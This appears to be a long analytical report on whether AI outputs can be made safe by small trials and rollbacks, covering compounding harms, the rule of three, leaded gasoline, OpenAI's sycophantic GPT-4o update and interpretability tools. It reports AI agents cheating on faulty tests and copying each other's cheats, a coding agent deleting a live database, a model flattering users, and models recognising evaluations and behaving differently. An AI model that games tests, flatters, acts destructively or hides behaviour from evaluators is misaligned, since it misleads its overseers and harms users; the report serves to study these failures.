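### Harm that doubles

Reaction time matters most when a harm compounds. If a harm doubles every D days and people take t days to stop it, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in the meantime.

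| Time taken to stop the harm | Harm doubles every 7 days | Harm doubles every day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | ×4 | ×16,384 |
| 7 days | ×2 | ×128 |
| 1 day | ×1.1 | ×2 |

A company that needs two weeks to notice a problem, trace it, decide what to do and revert can tolerate the slower harm but is far too slow for the faster one. Halving that time to 7 days reduces the faster harm by a factor of 128, whereas in Google's canary example, halving the reaction time only halved the damage.

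Small trials give a company limited extra time to react. If it starts with a tenth as many users, the harm needs 3.3 more doublings to reach the same size, which takes 23 more days for the slower harm but only about three for the faster one.

Growth like this stops when the harm runs out of people or machines to affect. The formula applies when each case causes more cases, as with a virus, a program that copies itself, a bank run or a bad habit that others imitate. Most faults don't grow this way. One failed web request, for example, doesn't cause another. AI could make some of the harms that do grow this way spread faster. If a harm spreads ten times as fast, people have to react ten times as fast to keep the damage the same, and there is a limit to how fast a person can read an alert.

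Harm can also spread faster than people can react without repeatedly doubling. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world and withdrew it 78 minutes later, which is quick by most standards. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and reacted just as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company's main mistake was updating so many machines at once, and a faster reaction would have helped much less than a staged rollout.

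Sometimes the damage is complete before anyone can react. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, erased a live website that the engineer Alexey Grigorev had asked it to update, along with a database holding years of course data. Because of a small setup error on his new laptop, the agent had treated the live site as something it could safely delete. Amazon's support staff helped Grigorev recover the data. He blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which removed the step where he would have caught the error.

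Tracing a failure to its cause can be slow as well, partly because people have reasons to dispute the cause. An organization that can't agree on what caused an outage will have trouble deciding what to revert. Nolan also reports on a series of outages at Amazon in early 2026. Internal documents cited AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that reference was gone by the time the company met to discuss the outages. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI.

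### Cheating that spreads among agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work, so a bad habit could spread among them at machine speed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, for example by writing code that produced the answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead.

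Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see what six neighbors had submitted in the previous round. One agent in each network was instructed to cheat every time. Where the honest agents kept quiet, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later, doubling about every two rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agent can probably finish such a round in minutes, so a human supervisor who checked once a day would find cheating well established.

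Quick detection did not solve the problem either. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the agents' code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the team's shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one then cheated. Reverting a decision helped only partly. 96% of agents copied a teammate's cheat when the record showed that it had been accepted, and 68% still did when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

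Agents rarely cheated if the record was empty and nobody had told them that passing code would be accepted. Deleting a rejected cheat from the record would therefore probably help more than labeling it. Starting again with new agents did help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose earlier record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. A company can delete rejected cheats and bring in new agents automatically and immediately, if it knows that something is wrong.

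Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test before anyone had labeled the cheat as accepted, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came afterward. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

This evidence is limited. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. In the networks, cheating disappeared on the second problem. The results also varied greatly by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Still, a company that tests its agents one at a time would miss the behavior, since the model Vaid used in the networks cheated only 7% of the time when working alone.

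### Letting AI do the checking

AI can also increase testing capacity, and it already has in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, a day after the models found it. No human referee could have checked a major result that quickly.

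Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) quotes Thang Luong, who leads some of the company's mathematics work, warning of "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. This is a problem for mathematicians who want to understand the proofs, but not for someone who only needs to know that a correctly stated theorem is true. Proofs are therefore the clearest case where checking can keep up with generation.

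When code has good tests, a computer can run thousands of them in the time a person takes to read one page of it. AI can also write more tests and review the code. In the Faros data, AI agents reviewed a quarter of all pull requests, up from none in the company's earlier study. Incidents still rose, so either the AI reviewers weren't good enough or there weren't enough of them.

Much depends on how good the tests are. Nolan cites a study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that passed a well-known coding test. In Vaid's experiments, the faulty test gave the agents a reason to cheat. A weak test is worse than it looks when a capable AI is trying to pass it, because the AI may find a way to pass without producing something that works, and running the test faster only lets it find one sooner.

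Every trial in the physical world involves some waiting. Suppose a six-week trial takes one week of setup and analysis and five weeks of waiting for effects to appear. If AI makes the setup and analysis instant, a company with room for 240 trials at a time can complete 48 a week instead of 40. That is a 20% gain, while the generation rate has risen by 900%. Google DeepMind makes the same point about laboratories, where cells take time to grow and reactions take time to finish even when robots do the work. Robotic laboratories are also expensive, and James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can mostly automate only some chemistry experiments. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

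Running more trials in parallel avoids the waiting problem, but it requires more test subjects or materials. A phase 3 drug trial needs 300 to 3,000 people, so running 400 at once would require 120,000 to 1.2 million volunteers, many of them with the disease their trial targets.

AI could reduce the number of trials needed for each success by proposing better candidates. Google DeepMind describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two drugs from his own knowledge of the field, and Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's choices worked and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are too few to prove much. But if AI raised the share of candidates that work from one in fifty to one in five, researchers would need a tenth as many trials for each success.

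This helps people find benefits faster, but it helps less with safety. A drug that works on liver cells can still damage the heart, for example, so every candidate people want to use still needs its own trial for harm.

Social effects are even harder to test quickly. A school system that wants to know whether an AI tutor improves exam results has to wait for the exams. If it wants to know whether children who grow up with the tutor become worse at working alone, it may have to wait ten years. More computing power doesn't shorten either wait, and running many such trials at once would mix up their effects.

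### Whether good outputs need practice first

Another reason to think generation won't get far ahead of testing is Reed's (2026) argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI can't become good at most things without practice in the real world. Coding is an exception because code is text and the internet is full of it. For most other tasks, people have written descriptions and advice but left no record of the work itself. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

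Reed doesn't think simulation can substitute for real-world experience, because an AI in a data center can't tell whether it is getting better at a skill without access to the real thing. Some of the information doesn't exist until a product reaches customers, because nobody knows what they will choose. AI companies would therefore have to deploy their systems in one industry after another, which would be slow and very expensive, and very capable AI would arrive only as fast as that deployment allowed. Reed calls this great news but admits that part of the argument is a guess.

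If he is right, trial and revert has some protection without anyone doing anything extra. An AI that designs bridges would have to wait to see whether its bridges stood or fell before it could design much better ones, and people would learn from the same bridges.

His argument limits how good the outputs are, but throughput depends on how many there are. An AI with little practice can still produce 400 plausible designs a week. That may even be the worst case for testers, since most of the designs will be bad but all will look worth trying. The growing backlog of hypotheses suggests that this is already happening in science.

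AI has also produced good designs without much practice of the kind Reed has in mind. Chenna's program found its radio chips in a simulator, and Co-Scientist chose its liver drugs largely from published research. Where a field has an accurate simulator or a large literature, AI can apparently generate good designs somewhat ahead of real-world trials. Once a system has practiced, all of its copies can use what it learned, so ten thousand copies could produce designs at a rate that doesn't depend on how long the practice took.

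Reed's argument is strongest for tasks like running a company or winning an election, where no good simulator exists. Even there, the feedback that makes an AI more capable tends to come sooner than the feedback that reveals harm. For example, a company can learn within weeks whether people enjoy talking to its AI companion, but it may take years to learn whether they have fewer friends.

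## Whether harms show up in a trial

A trial protects people only from the harms it reveals. The maker of an AI companion could run a thousand trials at once, switch off any version within a minute, and still never learn that its users were losing their friends.

Observability, the chance that a trial reveals a harm and somebody recognizes it, can be low for four reasons:

1. The harm is rare, and by luck nobody in the trial suffers it.
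2. The harm comes late, after the trial has ended.
3. The harm happens during the trial, but nobody measures it.
4. The harm is hidden, because people or a training process selected the output for looking good on the same checks that people use to find harm.

A bigger trial helps detect rare harms, but it helps much less with harms that appear late, aren't measured or are hidden. In those cases, it can make people more confident in the wrong conclusion.

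### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose 10,000 people use a new output and none of them comes to harm. The output may still be harmful, and a short calculation shows how harmful. If each user has the same probability p of coming to harm, independently of the others, the probability that all n users escape is

(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the luckier a clean result would have to be. By convention, statisticians stop believing in that much luck when its probability falls below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

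p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three says that if a complication has not occurred in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of an operation with no complications, or when they have not yet had a disaster of their own. The approximation is good above about 30 cases. For smaller trials, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for ten patients is 26% instead of 30%.

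| Users without harm | Highest plausible rate of harm | People harmed at that rate among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 360,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 3,600 |

The first two rows match the ends of the range the FDA gives for phase 3 drug trials. All the figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But even if a trial with 10,000 users finds no harm, the output could still hurt 360,000 people.

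A staged rollout limits this problem surprisingly well. If a stage with n users shows no harm, the highest plausible rate of harm is 3/n, so a next stage with ten times as many users should harm at most about 30 people, however large n is. A company that goes from 10,000 users to 1.2 billion in one step risks harming 360,000 people. If it grows about tenfold at a time, it needs five steps and risks harming about 30 people at each step before it notices the harm and stops. This is probably the best mathematical argument for trial and revert. It assumes that someone recognizes the harms and that 30 cases are tolerable (see *How large a single error may be*).

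When a trial misses harms, it is often because people didn't recognize them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If people recognize only a fraction q of the harms that occur, the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 3/n to 3/(qn). For example, if users report one harm in ten and 10,000 users report none, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 333, or 3.6 million people among 1.2 billion.

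Harm is even harder to recognize when it looks like ordinary misfortune. If a radio chip catches fire, the chip is obviously the cause, but nobody can tell from a single heart attack whether a drug caused it. Finding out requires comparing users with a control group, and the extra cases have to be distinguishable from chance differences. If a share b of people would suffer the misfortune anyway and the output adds d to that share, each group needs roughly 8b/d² people for an even chance of showing a clear difference. Suppose 1% of people would go to the hospital during the trial anyway, and the output sends an extra 1 in 3,333. Each group then needs about 890,000 people. If the harm were unmistakable, 10,000 users would very likely be enough to produce at least one case.

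The rule of three also assumes that the people in the trial resemble the people who come later. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that volunteers for drug studies may be unusually health-conscious or unusually ill, and that an average over all patients can hide a group for whom the drug is much more dangerous. Software has the additional problem that some later users are attackers. If one input in a million makes a program fail, ordinary users in a small trial will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time.

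### Leaded gasoline

Leaded gasoline went on sale in the United States in February 1923, because a lead additive made engines run more smoothly. The following year several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and in May 1925 the manufacturer suspended sales. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio and found no clear cases of poisoning from the finished fuel. Sales resumed after the committee reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted the research to continue.

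With leaded gasoline, people noticed a harm, stopped, ran a trial and acted on the result, but the result was wrong. Lead from exhaust builds up in the body over years. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues linked higher levels of lead in children's baby teeth to lower scores on intelligence tests. The United States had already begun to reduce the lead in gasoline, and it banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

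Wentworth (2022) uses leaded gasoline as an example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on the limits of trial and error in AI. He argues that only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the problem, which is what ended up happening. Adding drivers to the Ohio study would not have helped much, because even a study of 25,000 drivers over the same few months would have ended too soon and left out children.

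Even if a company follows its first users for longer, it may discover a slow harm too late if it keeps expanding in the meantime. Suppose it starts with 1,000 users and doubles the number every month, and the harm takes a year to appear. When the first users fall ill, about four million people are using the output. The company could avoid this by staying at 1,000 users for a year, but it usually doesn't know whether a year is long enough, and a rival that didn't wait would have most of the customers by then.

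A better remedy is to find an early sign of the late harm. Doctors can measure lead in the blood long before it affects a child's schooling, so a trial of a few months could have shown that leaded gasoline was adding lead to people's bodies. But somebody has to know that lead in the blood is a bad sign, and in 1925 some people did. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the leading American expert on industrial lead poisoning, opposed the fuel at the Surgeon General's conference that May because doctors had long known that lead was a poison.

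The case supports Wentworth less than it first appears to, because existing knowledge pointed to the harm that testing missed, and the authorities gave more weight to the short trial. People will have less of that knowledge when an AI proposes a material or drug unlike any they have used before. Wildavsky would say that they must then learn from small doses, but leaded gasoline shows that this can go badly when a dose takes decades to act.

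### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can run a proper trial and still measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, none of which OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release the update.

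OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good responses and then using reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's responses and training makes highly rated ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

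OpenAI then checked the updated model in several ways. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally showed good results. Its safety evaluations focused on what a malicious user could do with the model. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test. It gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their feedback, preferences and patterns of use with those of people on the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it.

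The only warning came from expert testers, employees who talk at length with each new model before its launch. Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the model because its numbers were good, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
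| Thursday, April 24 | Began the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday, April 27 | Saw clearly that the behavior was unacceptable, and that night changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm |
| Monday, April 28 | Began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

A supporter of trial and revert can fairly count this as a success. Within about two days of full release, OpenAI discovered a fault that its evaluations had missed. It reduced the fault the same night and removed it about a day later. The episode took less than a week, compared with decades for leaded gasoline. In response, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B test looked good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first.

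OpenAI tried the sycophantic GPT‑4o update in an A/B test, and the results favored launching it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company discovered the fault only after giving the update to everyone, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A small trial is meant to catch such faults before a full release, but a larger one would not have helped here. People tend to like flattery, so the test counted the harm as a benefit, and adding more users would have made OpenAI more certain that the update was an improvement.

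The test also wasn't independent of the training, because OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of both. A model that had learned to win approval at the expense of honesty was therefore bound to do well.

The harm was also easy to notice, because people can recognize extravagant flattery even if they enjoy it for a day or two. A model that flattered more skillfully, for example by agreeing with people only where they were unsure of themselves, might have scored better in the A/B test and drawn no complaints, because the people it influenced most would have been the least likely to object. When OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, some users fought to keep it (see *Whether an output can be undone*).

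For superhuman outputs, the failure of the A/B test matters more than the speed of the rollback. OpenAI could roll the model back quickly because users saw what was wrong, but a superhuman output may do harm that users can't see.

### Measuring more and trusting experts

One response is to measure more things. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would probably have revealed this fault, but it would have taken longer. A company could also track changes in how often people quarrel with their families, quit their jobs or stop taking medicine after talking with the model.

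If a company tracks 100 unrelated measures and uses the usual 5% threshold for a significant difference, a harmless update will set off about five false alarms. With a stricter threshold, the company gets fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Hammad and colleagues point out that drug researchers usually define harms less precisely than benefits, and that random errors of classification tend to make a harm look smaller. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of liver damage from 1% to 2%, and careless diagnosis adds about two false cases per hundred patients to each group. The researchers then see a rise from 3% to 4%, which looks much less alarming and takes a larger trial to confirm.

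Another response is to let expert testers block a launch without numbers to back them up, as OpenAI has promised to do. How well this works depends on how often the testers are wrong. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would hold back 30 of the 50 faulty ones along with 190 sound ones. This is worthwhile if holding back an update means spending a week finding out what is bothering the testers, but not if it means abandoning the update.

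Experts may also be less useful for judging superhuman outputs, which are likely to feel odd whether or not they are safe. An experienced engineer might well feel that something was off about one of Chenna's radio chips, even though it was better than a conventional one. The GPT-4o testers had an advantage because they were judging conversation, and nearly everybody is good at telling when a conversation has become strange.

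### Selecting for faults that nobody sees

The output that looks best is usually worse than it looks, even when the AI isn't flattering or deceiving anyone. Suppose an AI proposes many designs and people pick the one with the highest test score. Each score is the design's true quality plus some error, and the errors are as large as the real differences between designs. The winner then usually scores highest partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky. Its score overstates its quality by about 1.1 times the typical error with ten designs, and by about 2.3 times with 1,000. If the test stays the same, generating designs faster therefore makes the winning score more misleading.

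A fresh test removes this bias, because the luck that helped the output win does not carry over. A trial in actual use is a fresh test if nobody has already selected the output on the measure that the trial uses. Under that condition, trial and revert has an advantage over relying on a simulator. OpenAI's A/B test did not meet it.

Wentworth's essay makes a stronger argument. He accepts that people in most fields succeed by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and he thinks humanity would probably survive AI if that process worked for AI too. So he asks how the process can fail. Two failures people often mention are a sudden jump in capability, after which the first design has to be right, and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive. Wentworth thinks certain more ordinary failures are more robust.

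His first example is an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive now sees less of it, so the software gets worse over time. Nobody has to intend this, because rewarding programmers for fewer visible errors is enough to favor silent ones.

Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's ratings, can fix some faults and teach the model to conceal others. One system that people trained to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand in front of the ball so that it only looked like it was grasping it. People who repeat the training until they see no problems may be left with problems they can't see.

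Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that iteration can partly work, since a method can fix some problems, hide others, and still be good enough to keep people safe. He thought training on human feedback would probably help if people didn't overuse it.

Ngo and Wentworth could both be right. Suppose a model has 90 obvious faults and 10 subtle ones, and each round of checking removes 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones. After two rounds, about one obvious fault and eight subtle ones remain. The model has far fewer faults, as Ngo would expect, and nearly all the remaining ones are hard to see, as Wentworth would expect. On these numbers, people should keep checking.

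Suppose an AI's outputs contain 100 faults, 90 obvious and 10 subtle, and training removes 72 of the obvious ones but makes the other 18 subtle. The total falls to 28, but the number of subtle faults rises from 10 to 28. If people would have caught and reverted the obvious faults in a small trial anyway, the training has done more harm than good. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often training hides a fault instead of removing it.

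Wentworth also replied to Ngo that companies will fix visible problems anyway because their customers complain, so safety researchers add little by working on the same problems. He put the probability that iteration fails to align AGI close to 1. Ngo didn't think Wentworth's arguments could support such confidence, and he seems to be right, because examples of how a process can fail don't establish how often it will. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later response to Wentworth, explores whether people could start with a somewhat powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does, but says that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

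Some evidence suggests that the incentive to look good affects current models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Choosing between models by their scores on these evaluations would tend to favor those that cheat more successfully.

### Knowing what to look for

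In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The generator works as promised, the plans spread, and many people have clean power. Nobody asked whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. The AI wasn't concealing this and would have said yes, but it had no reason to bring it up. A trial could run for years in thousands of homes without revealing the danger, because the danger doesn't come from using the generator as intended.

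Wentworth doubts that routinely asking the AI what might go wrong would be enough. He gives the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. To the lord, the process looks no more dangerous than a religious ceremony. One AI adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another tells him the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little to judge between them, even if they debate. He could follow the recipe himself, but then he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

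The lord's position is better than Wentworth suggests. Once someone tells him the powder explodes, he can have a servant light a pinch in an open field. Checking a specific warning is often much easier than thinking of it, so if an AI lists possible harms, a trial can look for ones that would otherwise go unmeasured. Someone who thought to ask whether the generator could become a bomb could check with physicists before publishing the plans.

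The lord can't check a reassurance as easily as a warning. If an adviser tells him that a powder is harmless, lighting a pinch rules out only one kind of harm. A dishonest adviser could also waste his time with a thousand false warnings, each of which would need a test. So asking an AI for warnings helps most when the AI is honest and good at ranking dangers, and people can only partly confirm either quality by trying the AI out.

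Wentworth's last point, which he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that trial and error can't show how to reach goals that nobody can measure soon enough. A campaign can discover by trial and error what makes Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. OpenAI had much the same difficulty with GPT-4o, since it could quickly measure whether people liked an answer, but not whether the answer was good for them.

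### Models that suspect a test

A product can also pass a test by detecting it and behaving differently while it runs. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from 2009 to 2015 with software that detected official emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may come to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

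AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, but its good behavior becomes weaker evidence that it is safe. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a model is unsafe, and a safe model passes the test 99% of the time. If an unsafe model would pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to about 2%. If an unsafe model detects the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 9.6%.

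Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the models were so aware of being tested that Apollo didn't believe it could learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments.

Watching a model in real use, instead of in a staged test, can reveal some harms that the test would miss. A model released to 1% of the public is doing real work, so it has no artificial setup to recognize. If it would mislead ordinary customers at full scale, it will probably mislead some of these customers too. But a small release won't reveal harms that require opportunities it doesn't offer. For example, a model that would misuse control over a whole power grid can behave well while it controls one substation.

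Finding harms in real use also requires someone to look for them. Volkswagen's cars polluted for years on real roads, where testers could have measured the harm, but the official tests took place in laboratories.

### Reading a model's internal states

If a model's behavior can mislead people, they can try to look inside it. A language model represents what it is processing as activations, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at Anthropic that puts activations into words. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description. A second copy gets only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to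 carry information about what was going on inside the model.

Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. This was necessary because the tool's training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

Such tools can help explain a suspiciously good result. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The model might have become safer, or it might have learned to recognize the tests, and repeating them could not have shown which. A team at Anthropic therefore altered the model's internal activity to counteract its awareness of being tested, and used this in its audit.

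Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this work has become more urgent because models now do more of their thinking without writing it out. People who monitor only what a model writes may therefore catch fewer problems. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

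*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic about using such tools to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little". The rule of three has the same limitation. When people recognize only a fraction q of harms, the highest plausible rate after a clean trial is 3/(qn), which nobody can calculate without knowing how small q is. Researchers can estimate q by planting faults in a model and counting how many the tool finds. In one such exercise, AI agents with Anthropic's translation tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

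Wentworth's objection also applies to these tools. If a company retrains a model every time a tool finds something bad and stops when it finds nothing, it may be selecting for bad thoughts that the tool can't read. This selection is weaker if the company uses the tool only to decide whether to release a model, rather than using its readings as a training signal. But a company that discards enough models because of one tool's readings will still select for whatever that tool misses.

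A chip or a drug has no activations to read, but the AI that designed it does. In the fusion example, a tool that reads them might reveal that the AI had associated the generator with a weapon, even though nobody had asked about weapons. This would catch only dangers that the AI had represented. If a drug damages the liver after ten years and neither the AI nor anyone else knows it will, people will find out only when patients are harmed.

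## How large a single error may be

If people will discover some harms only by suffering them, each harm has to be small enough for them to recover and try again.

### Losses that add up and losses that end the trials

Suppose each AI output earns a company $10,000 on average but has a 0.1% chance of costing it $1 million. Over 1,000 outputs, the company can expect to earn $10 million and lose about $1 million. Two or three such losses would hurt, but the company could cover them from its earnings and learn from them, so trial and error is sound here even if nobody understands the outputs.

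Now suppose the 0.1% is a chance of ruin, so the company has to survive each trial to reach the next. If every trial carries the same independent probability p of ruin, the company survives n trials with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of ruin per trial | Survives 100 trials | Survives 1,000 trials | Survives 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
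| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To keep the total risk of ruin near 1% over 1,000 outputs, each output can carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this for a single output would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Running them makes no sense if the trials could themselves cause ruin, because at a true risk of 1 in 100,000, 300,000 trials would carry a 95% chance of ruin. The evidence has to come from theory or from trials too small to cause ruin, and small trials help only if their results hold at full scale.

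The table assumes a constant risk, but people who learn from their trials should be able to lower it. If the risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves after every 100 outputs, the risks add up to no more than 0.2 however long people continue, and they have about an 82% chance of never being ruined. If it halves only five times and then stays at 1 in 32,000, ruin is certain eventually. A company that tries 400 outputs a week gets through 32,000 in about a year and a half, so even a risk this small can become pressing when outputs are generated faster.

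### Local harm and systemic ruin

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole. He calls a disaster endurable if people can recover from it or cope with it, and terminal if it kills or permanently cripples its victims. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom says that people can't meet such risks by trial and error, because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". They need the foresight to anticipate new threats and the willingness to pay for prevention. He thinks this will be difficult because people formed their habits around disasters that humanity as a whole survived, such as epidemics, car accidents and Chernobyl. His list of possible existential disasters includes a superintelligence with badly chosen goals.

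In a footnote, Bostrom allows a partial exception for meteors, because small ones have hit the Earth and help people estimate the chance of one large enough to destroy the species. He adds that most serious existential risks have no such precedent. Supporters of trial and revert hope, in effect, to create precedents deliberately, by allowing small errors that help them estimate the risk of large ones.

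Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, distinguish harms that stay local from those that can spread through a whole system and do irreversible damage. When harm stays local, people can weigh benefits against harms, rely on evidence and tinker. When it can spread, evidence of ruin arrives too late to be of use, so they want the people who propose an action to show with near certainty that it is safe. They also reject the argument that a risk can be ignored because nothing has gone wrong so far, since anyone still running trials must have avoided ruin in the earlier ones.

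Their test suits superhuman outputs because people can often judge whether a harm could spread without knowing what the harm would be. An engineer who can't explain one of Chenna's radio chips can still see that a fault in one phone won't spread to others. Nobody could assume that about a new microbe or a self-copying program.

Taleb and colleagues' examples show that the test is harder to apply than it sounds. They accept small amounts of nuclear power, because people have studied the risks closely and an accident stays local, but they would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can crossbreed with wild plants. Almost 90% of American corn was already genetically modified when they wrote, and the ruin they feared has not followed. They would reply that this proves little, but the ability to spread is not enough to cause ruin, since a gene can reach every field in a country and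 have almost no effect.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so that any real chance of it outweighs any benefit. Taken literally, this would forbid everything, including waiting, because no one can prove that an action has exactly zero chance of causing ruin. They avoid this by counting some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but superhuman AI outputs have no such record.

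### Learning by asking a mentor

Computer scientists have studied whether a program can learn without ever making a fatal mistake. In online learning, a program called an agent faces one situation after another and must perform well while it learns. Standard methods essentially try every behavior and keep what works. Their guarantees are about the agent's total payoff, so the agent can make any number of terrible mistakes as long as its average loss per step shrinks toward zero.

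Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum with a product. At each step in their model:

1. The agent observes a situation, described by n numbers.
2. It either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.
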